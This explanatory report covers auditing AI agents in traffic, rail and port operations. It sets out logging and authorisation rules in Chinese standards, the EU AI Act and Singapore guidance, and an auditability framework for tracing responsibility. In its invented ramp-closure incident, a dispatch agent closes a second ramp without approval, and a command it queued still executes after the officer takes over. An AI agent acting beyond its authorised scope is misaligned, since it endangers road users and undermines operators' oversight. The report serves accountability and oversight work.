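# Auditing transport AI agents: logs, authorisation chains and handover records for tracing responsibility

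## What transport agents do and what an investigator needs to know

A transport agent is software that perceives traffic or operating conditions, decides, and acts or proposes an action, with some autonomy. A fixed-time traffic signal is not an agent, because an engineer chose every change of its lights in advance. Operators of roads, railways, ports, waterways and airspace use agents to watch traffic, warn of danger, support emergency command and dispatch vehicles, trains and ships. Published definitions are similar. Jiangsu Internet Association's *Application guide for agent-based traffic control and management systems* (2026), an industry standard for Chinese expressways, defines an agent as software or hardware that can perceive its environment, make decisions and carry out actions. China's national guidelines of May 2026 add memory and interaction, according to Xinhua's *China unveils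 guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

Nobody chooses an agent's particular actions in advance, so after an accident an investigator has to reconstruct how the action was chosen. This is harder because several agents and people usually share the work. For example, one program detects a stopped lorry, another recommends a closure, a person clicks "approve", and a third program lowers the barrier. To establish who did what, and with whose permission, the investigator depends on records that the operator made at the time.

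Operators are already past deciding whether to use such systems. In May 2026 the National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), a US body that supports highway operators, brought 20 transport agencies and national partner organisations to Sacramento to discuss AI in transportation systems management and operations (TSMO). NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2026) records that discussion had moved on from whether to use AI to how to pay for it, contract for it, govern it and staff it. In China, the Ministry of Transport's first list of exemplary agent projects, *综合交通运输大模型智能体创新应用典型案例（第一批）* (2025), has 102 entries, with figures that the operators supplied.

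### Four kinds of agent

The four main jobs of agents that run traffic are monitoring, warning, emergency command and dispatch optimisation. China's Ministry of Transport encourages all four in its guidance *“人工智能+交通运输”典型应用场景建设指引（第一批）*, which includes scenarios for road monitoring, fog-patch warning, emergency decision models and port dispatch. One product often does more than one of these jobs.

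Monitoring agents turn camera, radar and toll data into a description of what is happening. On the Shoufa Group's expressways in Beijing, a "digital monitor" recognises 46 types of incident with over 90% accuracy and has replaced 70% of the screen-watching that people used to do. An investigator will therefore find fewer people who remember what was on the screens.

Warning agents identify developments that somebody needs to know about. On the stretch of the Yangtze between the Three Gorges and Gezhouba dams, an agent follows the tracks of ships and warns of abnormal ones 120 seconds ahead. It has identified more than 900 risk events and made over 300 dispatch suggestions. Staff decide whether to act on the suggestions, and have adopted more than 95% of them. Such a high rate could mean that the advice is very good or that staff have stopped checking it, and nobody can tell which from the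 rate alone.

Emergency-command agents plan the response once an incident has begun. At the command centre of Jilin's provincial transport department, an agent named "Lu'an Zhinang" generates emergency plans and helps to coordinate those who carry them out. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026), a review of language models in traffic control, describes similar software that assembles the facts of an incident and proposes a response to an incident commander, with explicit approval among the checks. Southeast University's agent on the G2 Beijing–Shanghai expressway goes further by issuing the control commands as well as drawing up the plan, with a response delay of at most ten seconds. That would leave a person little time to review the plan, though the delay may be measured only from the moment somebody approves it.

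Dispatch-optimisation agents allocate scarce capacity, such as berths, locks, trains and green time at junctions. One agent schedules ships through 28 locks on the northern Jiangsu section of the Grand Canal, which serves over 2,600 vessels a day. It handles more than 99% of dispatching automatically and has cut waiting times by more than 20%.

### Advice and command

The two emergency-command agents show that an agent's job does not determine whether it only advises. The Beijing monitor, the Three Gorges agent and the Jilin agent give people information, warnings or plans, while the G2 and Grand Canal agents send instructions. Other agents on the list from China's Ministry of Transport also exercise control. One retimes signals at 100 junctions in Guangzhou, Chongqing and elsewhere, a Shanghai metro system simulates train operating plans and adjusts them automatically, and a driverless delivery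 vehicle controls its own motion and needs a human takeover at most once per 100 kilometres. Ramp control can be just as consequential for drivers, who may wait up to four minutes to merge onto the eight-mile "smart freeway" that opened in Temecula, California, in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *California tests smart freeway that could make drivers wait four minutes* (2026).

One of the better-documented cases of command is on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where learning agents set the speed limits that drivers see, through 67 controllers along 17 miles of road. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the agents in a traffic simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward, and then deployed them directly on the road. A mask removes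 invalid choices before the agents can select them, and safety guards intervene where a speed limit would still break a real-world constraint. By April 2024 the system had made about ten million decisions, and the learned policy was in control without a guard intervening up to 98% of the time. Preliminary data in a follow-up by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System*, show a 26% lower crash rate.

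The guards make an investigation harder because no one can tell from a sign alone which component set the limit. Two signs a mile apart could show the same limit, one because the learned policy chose it and the other because a guard overrode the policy.

Agents built around large AI models have been tested much less. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 such systems and separated those that support a human decision from those that execute a bounded action. Fourteen could use the observed effect of one decision to change a later one, but thirteen of these had not been tested beyond simulation. Only one of the 42 had gone through a controlled real-world evaluation, and none had evidence of sustained routine service.

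This differs from the ministry's list, which includes canal locks and metro lines in daily use, mostly because the two sources count different things. The ministry collected operators' accounts of systems at work, whereas Sabir and colleagues wanted published evidence of where a system ran, for how long and with what effect. They also considered only large AI models, which leaves out Nashville. Use is what matters for an audit, because an agent can close a ramp whether or not anyone has evaluated it well. Sabir and colleagues conclude that final authority should stay with accountable humans or with specialist systems that others can verify independently.

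### The five questions

An event record describes a single observation, decision, approval, command, result or change of control. A log lists event records in time order. In an audit, an investigator uses these records to reconstruct what happened and checks it against the rules that applied.

Authorisation is permission to act that a responsible person or body grants to someone else or to an agent. Its scope defines which actions are allowed, where, for how long and under what conditions. For example, a harbour master might authorise a dispatch agent to assign berths 1 to 4 until midnight. If the agent assigns berth 5, it has exceeded its scope, even if the choice is sensible. A handover is any transfer of control between an agent and a person, between two agents or between two people. A takeover is a handover in which a person assumes control from an agent, whether or not the agent requested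 it.

With these terms, the investigator's five questions are:

- Who triggered the action, by supplying the observation or request that set it off?
- Who decided on it?
- Who executed it, by sending or carrying out the command?
- Who took over, and when did control really change hands?
- Who exceeded their authority, by acting without a grant or outside its scope?

"Who" may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

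Answering all five questions does not settle who is to blame, because causing, deciding, being accountable and being liable are different things. Something causes an outcome if, without it, the outcome would not have happened or would have been less bad. Fog can cause a crash in this sense, but it cannot decide, because deciding means selecting one action when another was available. An agent can do that, at least in a functional sense.

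Accountability belongs to a role, and whoever holds that role must answer for the outcome even if somebody else did the work. Highway agencies know this distinction from ordinary management. NOCoE's *Cybersecurity for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2026) applies it to security incidents, where the "responsible" party does the work, the "accountable" party answers for the outcome, and others give input or receive updates. Software can do the work, but it cannot be dismissed or answer to a minister, so a person or an organisation has to be accountable. Legal liability is separate, and means that a particular law requires a particular party to pay compensation or bear a penalty. An employer may be liable for a mistake that no manager knew about, and an official may resign over a failure for which no court would hold anybody liable.

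Even when people manage a road closure well, it can be unclear who decided on it. On 11 July 2026 Beijing's Miyun district issued red warnings for rainstorms and flash floods along a mountain section of the G45 expressway. According to China's Ministry of Transport (2026), Beijing's transport commission contacted the expressway managers in neighbouring Hebei, two national bodies gave guidance, and the authorities and road managers on both sides worked together to close the road. They told the public at 16:00, began controls at 19:00, had cleared the section by 20:00 and reopened it at 07:00 the next day. The account gives exact times, but the decision to close the road seems to have been shared among several bodies. The closure injured nobody and stranded no vehicles, so there was little reason to ask who had made the decision.

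### An invented incident

The incident below is invented, but its elements are fairly ordinary. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *2026年春节假期公路交通服务保障典型案例集* (2026), a collection of holiday traffic cases, describes 335 monitoring points that track fog patches on Liaoning's expressways, a Yunnan platform that triggers control plans automatically in bad weather, and a Jiangsu scheme that restricts entrances in stages as queues pass three, five and eight kilometres.

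| Time | Event in the invented incident |
|---|---|
| 07:42:10 | In fog, a monitoring agent detects a sudden slowdown. |
| 07:42:40 | A warning agent raises a serious alert. |
| 07:43:05 | An emergency-command agent proposes closing ramp A. |
| 07:43:50 | The duty officer approves the closure of ramp A for 30 minutes. |
| 07:44:00 | The dispatch agent closes ramps A and B. |
| 07:49:30 | The duty officer takes manual control. |
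| 07:49:42 | A queued agent command still executes and sends traffic onto the ambulance's route. |
| Afterwards | The ambulance arrives nine minutes late. |

The monitoring agent triggered the response, since its detection at 07:42:10 was the first event in the system and led to the alert and the proposal. The agent made no recommendations and closed no ramps. If its detection was correct, it worked as intended. An investigator also has to specify what each trigger set off. The detection set off the ramp closures, while the immediate trigger for the traffic on the ambulance's route was the command that executed at 07:49:42.

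The duty officer decided to close ramp A. The emergency-command agent had proposed the closure, but a proposal has no effect until somebody with authority accepts it, and the officer could have refused. The officer accepted it 45 seconds later, in fog, with a serious alert on the screen. (In the Jiangsu standard, "serious" is the top of three levels, for events such as major crashes and large-scale congestion.) Those conditions matter when judging how good the decision was, and perhaps how much blame the officer deserves. By contrast, no person chose to close ramp B, and the emergency-command agent never suggested it.

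The dispatch agent carried out both ramp closures at 07:44:00. Someone else had decided to close ramp A, but the agent itself decided to close ramp B.

The officer took over at 07:49:30, but a command issued before then still took effect twelve seconds later. This can easily happen, because a command may wait before it is carried out. The standard from the Jiangsu Internet Association gives each command one of three states (not executed, executing or executed). Whether manual control cancels waiting commands depends on how the engineers built the system. It would be an understandable mistake for an officer to assume that pressing the button had stopped everything.

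The dispatch agent clearly exceeded its authority by closing ramp B, because the officer had approved closing only ramp A. The officer and the agents that observed, warned and proposed stayed within their roles. The queued command is harder to judge. Suppose an agent issued it under a valid grant while it still had control. The agent acted within its authority if the rules require authority only when a command is issued, but not if they require it when the command is executed, because the takeover had already ended that authority. The 30-minute limit does not settle the question, because that approval ran until 08:13:50 and covered only the closure of ramp A.

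The officer and the dispatch agent therefore each appear in more than one answer, for different acts at different times. A single verdict of "the officer was in charge" or "the AI did it" would get most of those answers wrong, and would also confuse breaking a rule with delaying the ambulance. Closing ramp B broke the terms of the approval but may not have delayed the ambulance, while the queued command put traffic in its way and may have broken no rule. To say how much of the nine-minute delay each act caused, an investigator would have to compare the journey with one in which that act never happened, and the fog and the original slowdown might have delayed the ambulance anyway.

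## What rules require and what operators record

The times and actions in the invented incident were given, but a real investigator has only what the operator's systems recorded. Those records depend on what the rules require and what else the operator chose to keep. None of the rules closest to transport agents requires a log that would answer all five questions.

The rules that come closest to covering audits of transport AI agents are a Chinese national policy of May 2026 and two standards from Jiangsu province. The policy has a good deal on authority, but only the standards list log fields, and they have little on authority. European law will make logging compulsory for some road-traffic systems, but not before December 2027.

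### China's national policy on agents

China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), economic planning agency and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents on 8 May 2026. *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (Geopolitechs, 2026) includes a full English translation.

Item 6 of the Opinions divides decisions into three classes: those only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take autonomously. Users keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and to have the final say over it, and agents must not exceed the scope of the user's authorisation. The item calls for clear boundaries between the classes but does not specify who should draw them.

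The classes are easy to apply to a phone assistant, whose user is the phone's owner. In a control room, "user" could mean the duty officer at the console, the company that runs the road or the agency that owns it. If the user is the officer, closing a ramp would plausibly belong to the second class, and small changes to signal timing to the third. The dispatch agent in the invented incident would then have broken item 6 by closing ramp B, because the officer had authorised only ramp A. But if the user is the company, and it had given the agent general permission to close ramps in fog, the same closure might have been within scope.

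The user's final say over autonomous actions is also hard to interpret. On the northern Jiangsu section of the Grand Canal, an agent dispatches nearly all ships through the locks automatically, so presumably nobody reviews each decision beforehand. Final say there can only mean the power to overrule the agent afterwards or switch it off. An investigator would want to know whether anybody could have used that power.

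Item 7, on traceability, encourages research on blockchain and similar technologies so that others can verify and trace what agents do in key applications. It sets no log fields or retention period and places no duty on any particular operator. Item 19, on transport, supports developing agents for traffic safety supervision and for emergency command and dispatch, to detect violations, warn of infrastructure risks, supervise key vehicles and vessels, and respond quickly to accidents. It also aims to make road networks, waterways and airspace more efficient, but it does not mention records.

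Items 3 and 11 of the Opinions could matter more in the long run. Item 3 supports mandatory standards in several sectors, including transport. Under item 11, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulators are to decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors and key industries, and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. The Opinions do not list those sectors or industries. Geopolitechs expects transport suppliers to have to demonstrate traceability, testing and a safety architecture before they can sell their agents. That forecast is reasonable given item 3.

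### Whether the policy became enforceable in July 2026

Some reports describe the Opinions as law already in force. Forkast, a trade news site, says the Opinions and a set of measures on human-like AI services took effect in China as binding regulations on 15 July 2026.

Neither the Opinions nor the Cyberspace Administration's published answers to journalists give an effective date. Xinhua's report of 8 May, which the central government carried on its own website, calls the document "implementation guidelines" and gives no later date. When asked what would happen next, the Cyberspace Administration's official mentioned supporting policies, coordination between departments and monitoring of progress. The Opinions set no penalty for failing to keep a log.

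The date does belong to the other document. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that five Chinese authorities published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April, effective 15 July. Three of the five also issued the Opinions, so the two documents are easy to confuse.

On 1 July 2026, China's National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued separate security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The lawyer Sarah Zhao may have been referring to these guidelines in *China's new AI rules* (2026) when she listed AI agents among three regulatory developments that month.

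The Opinions still matter because ministries and local governments will probably base more specific rules on them. But an investigator should not assume that a missing agent log became an offence on 15 July.

### Log fields in the two Jiangsu standards

Only a provincial industry body specifies actual log fields. The Jiangsu Internet Association published two standards on 25 February 2026, both effective from 25 March. T/JSHLW 003 is the guide for expressway control agents cited earlier for its definition of an agent and its command states. T/JSHLW 002, *Architectural guide for multi-agent monitoring system in internet of vehicles* (2026), covers networks of agents in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud.

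Both are group standards, as the "T/" in their numbers indicates. Associations write these standards, and under China's Standardization Law organisations adopt them voluntarily. A road operator can still make one binding on a supplier by including it in a contract.

The Jiangsu highway standard sets out four kinds of record that matter for an audit:

| Record | Required fields | Minimum retention |
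|---|---|---|
| Operation log | Time, device number, operator, content, result | 1 year |
| Control command | Command ID, type, receiving device, content, time of issue, execution status, result feedback | None specific to commands |
| Incident | Incident ID, type, time, place, severity, description, handling status, person responsible, times of handling steps | 1 year |
| Traffic flow | Time, device, road section, lane, flow, speed, density, gap between vehicles | 6 months |

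Staff must be able to export the operation log and search it by time, type of operation and keyword. Tracing responsibility is one of the log's stated purposes. The log's list of fields ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and other information", so an operator may add fields but doesn't have to.

An investigator could reconstruct part of the invented incident from these records. The incident record would give the time and place of the slowdown, and two command records would show that the barriers on ramps A and B received an order to close at 07:44:00 and carried it out. The operation log should also contain the officer's click on "approve" at 07:43:50, if the system treats a click as an operation.

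The first problem is identifying who sent the two commands. A command record has a field for the device that received the command but none for the person or agent that issued it. The operation log does have an "operator" field, but the Chinese word (操作人) means a person who operates something, and the standard does not specify what to enter when software acts by itself. One system might enter the dispatch agent's account, while another might enter whoever had logged in at the console, in which case the log would show that the duty officer closed ramp B.

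The standard also doesn't require a record of approval for the particular action. It requires approval for any change to a user's or device's permissions, a log of the change, and a ban on acting beyond those permissions. An investigator could use these to learn whether the dispatch agent had permission to operate barriers at all. But the officer's approval that morning was for ramp A, for 30 minutes, and no required field holds those limits or ties the approval to a command ID. The rule that the agent must stay within its approval would be undecidable, meaning that the record lacks a field needed to tell whether the agent followed it.

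There is also no field for the agent's version. Suppliers change models, settings and instructions, sometimes often. If an investigator tests the dispatch agent three months later and it leaves ramp B open, the closure may have been a rare fault, or the supplier may have replaced the software since.

The last gap is in recording changes of control. Traffic managers must be able to intervene from the console and adjust signal timing, and the system has to respond within five seconds, but no field records when manual control began, who took it or when the agent got it back. The operation log might show the officer's takeover at 07:49:30 as just another operation, and it might not show a later return to automatic control at all if no person triggered it.

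A related weakness is that the command records contain the time of issue and a status, but no time of execution. For the queued command in the incident, the record would show that it was issued before the takeover and has since executed, but not whether it executed before or after 07:49:30, unless the device happened to include a time in its feedback. An operator could fix this by adding an execution timestamp to each record.

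### Decision logs in a network of vehicles

The vehicle-network standard requires agents in the cloud to keep raw sensor data for at least three months, and decision logs and execution results for more than one year. It does not list the fields a decision log must contain, so a log containing only "reduce speed, 14:02" might comply.

The unequal retention periods will make slow investigations harder. After the third month, an operator may have a log showing that an agent braked a line of vehicles because of an obstacle, but no images or radar data to show whether the obstacle existed. Raw video is expensive to store, so the shorter period is understandable. A sensible compromise would be to keep the sensor data around every reported incident for as long as the decision log, but the standard does not require this.

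On identity the vehicle-network standard is stronger than the highway one. Each agent receives its own digital certificate, which works as a kind of electronic passport, and two agents must check each other's certificates before they communicate. Permissions depend on an agent's role, and messages carry a signature or authentication code, a sequence number and a timestamp. If a message fails these checks, the receiver discards it and logs the failure. An operator that applied both standards could therefore find out which agent sent a given message, as long as somebody kept the message. Neither standard requires the certificate's identifier to appear in the decision log. (For privacy, the vehicle-network standard also reduces some timestamps to the minute.)

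The same standard allows arrangements that can make it hard to say which agent made a decision. One agent can advertise a task, receive bids from others and choose a winner based on ability, cost and reliability. When agents disagree, they are supposed to use a consensus algorithm to agree, within 200 milliseconds if the matter is urgent. An investigator would want the bids and votes to distinguish an agent that proposed a bad decision from one that voted against it. The general duty to keep decision logs might cover the bids and votes, but the standard does not mention them.

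Control can also move without human involvement. If a vehicle loses contact with the roadside, its own agent decides alone. If a roadside computer loses contact with the cloud, it continues with the policies it last stored. The failing agent has to send an alarm to the others, but the standard does not require a log of when the fallback began and ended. Since the cloud can send new models to vehicles and roadside units over the air, an agent that has been out of contact might be running an older version than its neighbours. Recorders inside vehicles come under separate rules.

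### Standards for agents in general

The Chinese standard that comes closest to what an investigator needs is *Technical requirements for construction of agents*, another voluntary group standard, which covers general-purpose agents rather than transport specifically. The Zhongguancun Smart City Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance published it on 12 June 2026, five weeks after the Opinions, and took its framework from them.

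Under this standard, an agent may not run a high-risk tool until the user has confirmed it. A tool can be software or a physical device, so a ramp barrier would qualify, but whether it is high-risk depends on the operator's risk assessment. The system must record the full chain of tool calls and how the agent generated, assessed, chose and changed its strategy. If the agent changes a plan midway, the record must include the trigger, content, reason, scope and effect of the change. The interaction log records who started each interaction, when it happened, its content and its result.

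The standard bans agents from acting beyond their permissions and lets authorised users pause an agent, take over from it or stop it. When an agent is interrupted, the system saves the task's current state, progress and context. Operators must also store task, operation and interface logs so that an auditor can connect them.

If the invented operator had followed all this, closing ramp B would have needed a confirmation, and the chain of tool calls would probably have shown that none existed. But the standard has gaps. Operators keep the tool-call logs "as needed", with no minimum period. Saving the state of the task at a takeover is useful, but no clause requires the name of the person who took over or the time control went back. And a supplier of signal controllers might reasonably argue that its product is not a general-purpose agent.

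The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) covers only agents on phones, personal computers and wearable devices that work with other companies' apps, so it is sometimes relevant to drivers but hardly to operators. It requires agents to record the instructions they receive and how they carry them out, and to let users review these records and take over.

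### Europe, ISO and Singapore

Unlike all of these, the EU's AI Act is binding law, backed by fines. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to retain the logs it controls. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

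Six months is half the period in the Jiangsu highway standard and could easily run out before a dispute begins. The division between provider and deployer also means an investigator may need logs from two organisations. A road operator might hold the record of its officer's click while the supplier holds the record of the model's output.

Article 12 defines logs by their purpose. They must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Records of ramp closures need a field similar to the last one, but the list does not cover traffic systems.

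Annex III of the EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component is, roughly, a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that closes lanes after a crash very likely qualifies, while one that only shortens queues may not. The entry does not mention railways, ports, waterways or airspace. Much of the equipment in rail, shipping and aviation comes under separate EU product laws, and the Act will apply to it mostly through future changes to those laws.

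European operators do not yet have to comply with these three articles. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Product liability law may still give road operators reasons to keep agent logs in the meantime.

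ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence: AI system logging*, could supply the fields that the Act leaves out. It is meant to describe common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. It was a draft international standard in 2025. Drafts can change before publication, so an operator citing it in a contract should check its status and name the exact edition. Even once final, the standard would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

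Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations in any sector. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls Singapore's approach bottom-up, in contrast to China's top-down approach with its 19 priority scenarios. The framework recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do and which tools it can access, giving each agent an identity traceable to a responsible person or department, and setting checkpoints that require human approval, such as before an irreversible action.

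For the duty officer in the invented incident, this would have meant deciding beforehand that every ramp closure needs its own approval. That is a better basis for establishing who decided than anything in the Jiangsu standards. But the framework creates no offence, so an investigator could use it as little more than a measure of good practice.

### What operators publish about their records

Operators may record much more than the rules require, but their published accounts give little indication of whether they do. None of the 102 cases on the list from China's Ministry of Transport gives the fields of a log, describes how staff approve an agent's individual actions or mentions a record of handovers. Such records may still exist, because each case is a single paragraph that the operator supplied to show what its system had achieved. But readers cannot tell from the list whether an audit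 would succeed.

A few of the figures suggest that some organisations are counting human decisions. The maritime authority at Yangshan, Shanghai's deep-water port, reports that duty officers have intervened 30% less often since an agent began helping with vessel traffic, so it must have counted interventions, or at least estimated them. The Three Gorges operator can report how many of its agent's suggestions staff adopted. The operator of Jiangsu's expressway agent reports that the agent issued 204 traffic-control suggestions over the 2025 National Day holiday, but not how many of them anyone followed, so the figure is little evidence of who decided.

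Two systems outside traffic control have the kind of traceability the Opinions encourage. The developers of a safety agent used on a dam and lock construction project on the Wu River in Chongqing say staff can trace each instruction from creation through execution to feedback. An assistant for dangerous air cargo, in use at Shenzhen and Urumqi airports, stores certificates on a blockchain. This protects the cargo documents but may not protect records of the agent's own actions.

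Several agents now write the records themselves. On 290 kilometres of expressway in Zhejiang, an agent on trial follows each incident on video and automatically records the type of event, the state of the vehicles, the blocked lanes and the progress of the rescue. Staff now enter 80% less by hand. This probably makes the record more complete, since people dealing with an emergency tend to fill in forms poorly. But if the agent misjudges which lane is blocked, the mistake affects both the response and the incident record, and there are fewer staff notes to check it against.

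A system covering 15,000 city buses in more than ten cities combines vehicle data, driver alarms and dispatch logs. It intervenes within milliseconds during a journey and automatically reviews accidents afterwards, cutting the time for a review from six to eight hours to minutes. However, when the system's own intervention may have contributed to an accident, an investigator should start from the underlying data because the automatic review is not independent.

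Filtering alarms can also make responsibility harder to trace. An agent on two expressways in Hebei can remove 95% of false alarms, and one on an expressway in Yunnan removes 97%. This helps staff, who would otherwise learn to ignore the alarms, but the filter will sometimes discard a true one. To find out why nobody responded to a crash, an investigator would need the discarded alarm and the reason the agent discarded it. Neither operator mentions keeping these records.

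Chinese metro operators have been more open about the problem of responsibility. In April 2026, a research consortium led by Qingdao Metro, with members including the Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen metros, published the *城市轨道交通人工智能应用指南*, a guide to AI in urban rail. The consortium calls AI's role in metro operations and the limits of its responsibility rather vague. It writes that the industry lacks a clear, uniform framework for dividing duties between AI and human decision-makers, reviewing the AI's output and assigning responsibility after abnormal events. It also notes that staff often cannot trace the basis of a model's output in complex situations.

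The consortium proposes a sensible remedy in which operators would list powers and duties, define what the AI does in monitoring, warning, suggesting and executing, and set thresholds at which people intervene. They would also establish procedures to trace abnormal events and hold people to account. For emergencies, the guide proposes a mobile command centre that shares orders, feedback on their execution and information about the movement of resources. All of this is advice, and the guide doesn't specify log fields or retention periods.

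The metros are also giving agents more work. At Qingdao Metro, an agent for the power supply now assigns repair tasks, and the company has abolished the jobs of the specialist dispatchers who used to assign them. The guide reports that fault-handling efficiency rose by more than 70% but doesn't define the measure. In Guangzhou, a maintenance agent triggers more than 500,000 work orders a year with at least 99% accuracy. If that means one order in a hundred is wrong, there would be about 5,000 wrong orders a year, and one sent to the wrong team could delay an important repair.

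Another Qingdao agent plans inspections of mechanical and electrical equipment, assigns the work, advises staff while they do it and then checks samples of the completed records. The number of human roles has fallen from five to two. Because the same agent assigns and checks the work, a mistaken assignment could also pass the check, and the process loses the evidence a second person used to provide.

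The guide also reports that during trial operation on Qingdao's Line 6, the large model that reasons about faults and the small model that diagnoses equipment did not fit together well, which made faults harder to locate. An investigator who knew only that "the power-supply agent" had made a diagnosis would not know which of the two models to examine.

Outside China, the speed-limit agents on Interstate 24 near Nashville are a rare published example of a system whose records show who or what made a decision. Zhang and colleagues reported how often the learned policy was in control without a guard intervening. Someone must have recorded or reconstructed the interventions, so an investigator might well be able to tell whether the policy or a guard set a particular limit. The reported figure alone does not show how long the operator keeps these records, or whether they include changes that staff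 make by hand.

### The requirements against the five questions

The table leaves out the Singapore framework and ISO/IEC 24970, which are guidance and a standard whose final text may differ from the draft.

| Document and force | Triggered | Decided | Executed | Took over | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions: national policy | Traceability encouraged, no fields | Three classes of decision, no fields | Traceability encouraged, no fields | User has the final say, no fields | Ban on exceeding authorisation, no fields |
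| Jiangsu highway standard: voluntary | Incident ID, time and place | "Operator" field, no approval of the particular action | Receiving device, status and result, but no sender or execution time | Manual intervention possible, no field for the change | Log of permission changes, no scope of individual approvals |
| Vehicle-network standard: voluntary | Raw sensor data for 3 months | Decision log for over 1 year, fields unspecified | Execution results for over 1 year | Alarm on fallback, no log entry specified | Certificates and roles, no required link to decisions |
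| Zhongguancun standard: voluntary | Who started an interaction, and when | Choice of strategy, confirmation of high-risk tools | Full chain of tool calls | Saved state of the task, no name or time | Ban on exceeding permissions, linked logs |
| EU AI Act: binding, for road traffic from December 2027 | Automatic event log, no traffic fields | As for triggers | As for triggers | People must be able to intervene, no specific field | No specific field |

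Execution has the best coverage and takeover has the worst, probably because engineers already log commands to repair equipment. A barrier fault shows up in the same record that an investigator would use, but engineers don't need to know the exact moment of a takeover to repair the barrier.

The table does not establish whether a particular operator has a given record. The ministry's list dates from December 2025, before either Jiangsu standard existed, so it cannot show whether anyone follows them. Even an operator that has adopted a standard may have three officers sharing one login, or clocks that differ by a minute, so its log could have every required field and still show the wrong person's name. An auditor therefore has to test the records, for example by picking an ordinary ramp closure from last month and asking the operator to produce the approval, the command and any change of control,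 without help from the staff who were on duty.

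## What a record must contain to settle who was responsible

An auditor who asks an operator for the record of last month's ramp closure has to know which fields to look for. The auditor can work this out by starting from the finding the audit should produce and identifying the evidence each part of it needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use large language models to choose and run software tools. Little in its analysis depends on the type of model, so it should apply just as well to a program that lowers ramp barriers.

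### The five parts of a finding

Nian and colleagues write a defensible finding as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit and c is the context in which it happened. The term ν is either "comply" or "violate", depending on whether the action followed a stated rule. The term r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the supporting record from alteration.

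In the invented incident, a finding about ramp B might be that the dispatch agent closed the ramp at 07:44:00 (s), ten seconds after the duty officer approved a response plan for a serious alert (c). The closure broke the rule that agents must stay within an approval (ν). The chain runs from the barrier controller to the dispatch agent and then to the officer whose approval the agent relied on (r). Digital signatures show that nobody has changed the records since (σ). The officer's place in the chain shows only where the agent's claim to authority came from.

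Each part of the finding depends on a different property of the record. Nian and colleagues call these properties dimensions of auditability and give each one two measures.

| Dimension | Part of the finding | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action (s) | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | Context (c) | Share of the run's phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
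| Policy checkability | Comply or violate (ν) | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Chain (r) | Share of actions with a complete chain; average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Protection (σ) | Level of protection; time it takes to verify the record |

A single measure per dimension could easily mislead. A log that lists every barrier command but omits the ramp number and sender records 100% of the actions but very little about any of them. Counting the phases of a run raises a similar problem. Suppose the incident had six phases (detection, warning, planning, approval, execution and manual control) and the officer kept manual control until 08:06. A log that left out only manual control would cover five of the six phases, or 83%, but miss 16.5 of the incident's 24 minutes.

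A closure counts as attributed only if every link in the authorisation chain can be identified from the record. For ramp A, the links are the barrier controller, the dispatch agent and the duty officer. A command record that names only the receiving device, like the one in the Jiangsu highway standard, covers one of these three links, so the closure counts as unattributed.

Protection against tampering has four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later changes are detectable. With digital signatures, an outsider can check the record without trusting the operator's system. Every other dimension depends on this one, because even a complete and detailed record is little use as evidence if somebody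 could have rewritten it after the accident.

The investigator's five questions fit this scheme fairly well. Who triggered the action and who took over are mostly matters of context, who decided and who executed it belong to the chain, and who exceeded their authority depends on whether the action followed a rule.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the ten measures reach thresholds chosen for the particular system. The other three measures, delay in discovery, average chain length and verification time, describe the quality of an audit or the effort it takes. The definition also depends on a set of rules, so a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim that an agent is "auditable" without knowing which rules and thresholds the supplier means.

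### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The main formal result concerns rules that software can check mechanically, such as "every ramp closure needs prior approval". The outcome of checking a record against such a rule is comply, violate or undecidable.

An auditor cannot decide a rule if a field it requires is missing from the records of every step that could help to decide it. For the approval rule, those steps include the officer's approval as well as the barrier command, so a required field missing from the command's record may still appear in the approval's record.

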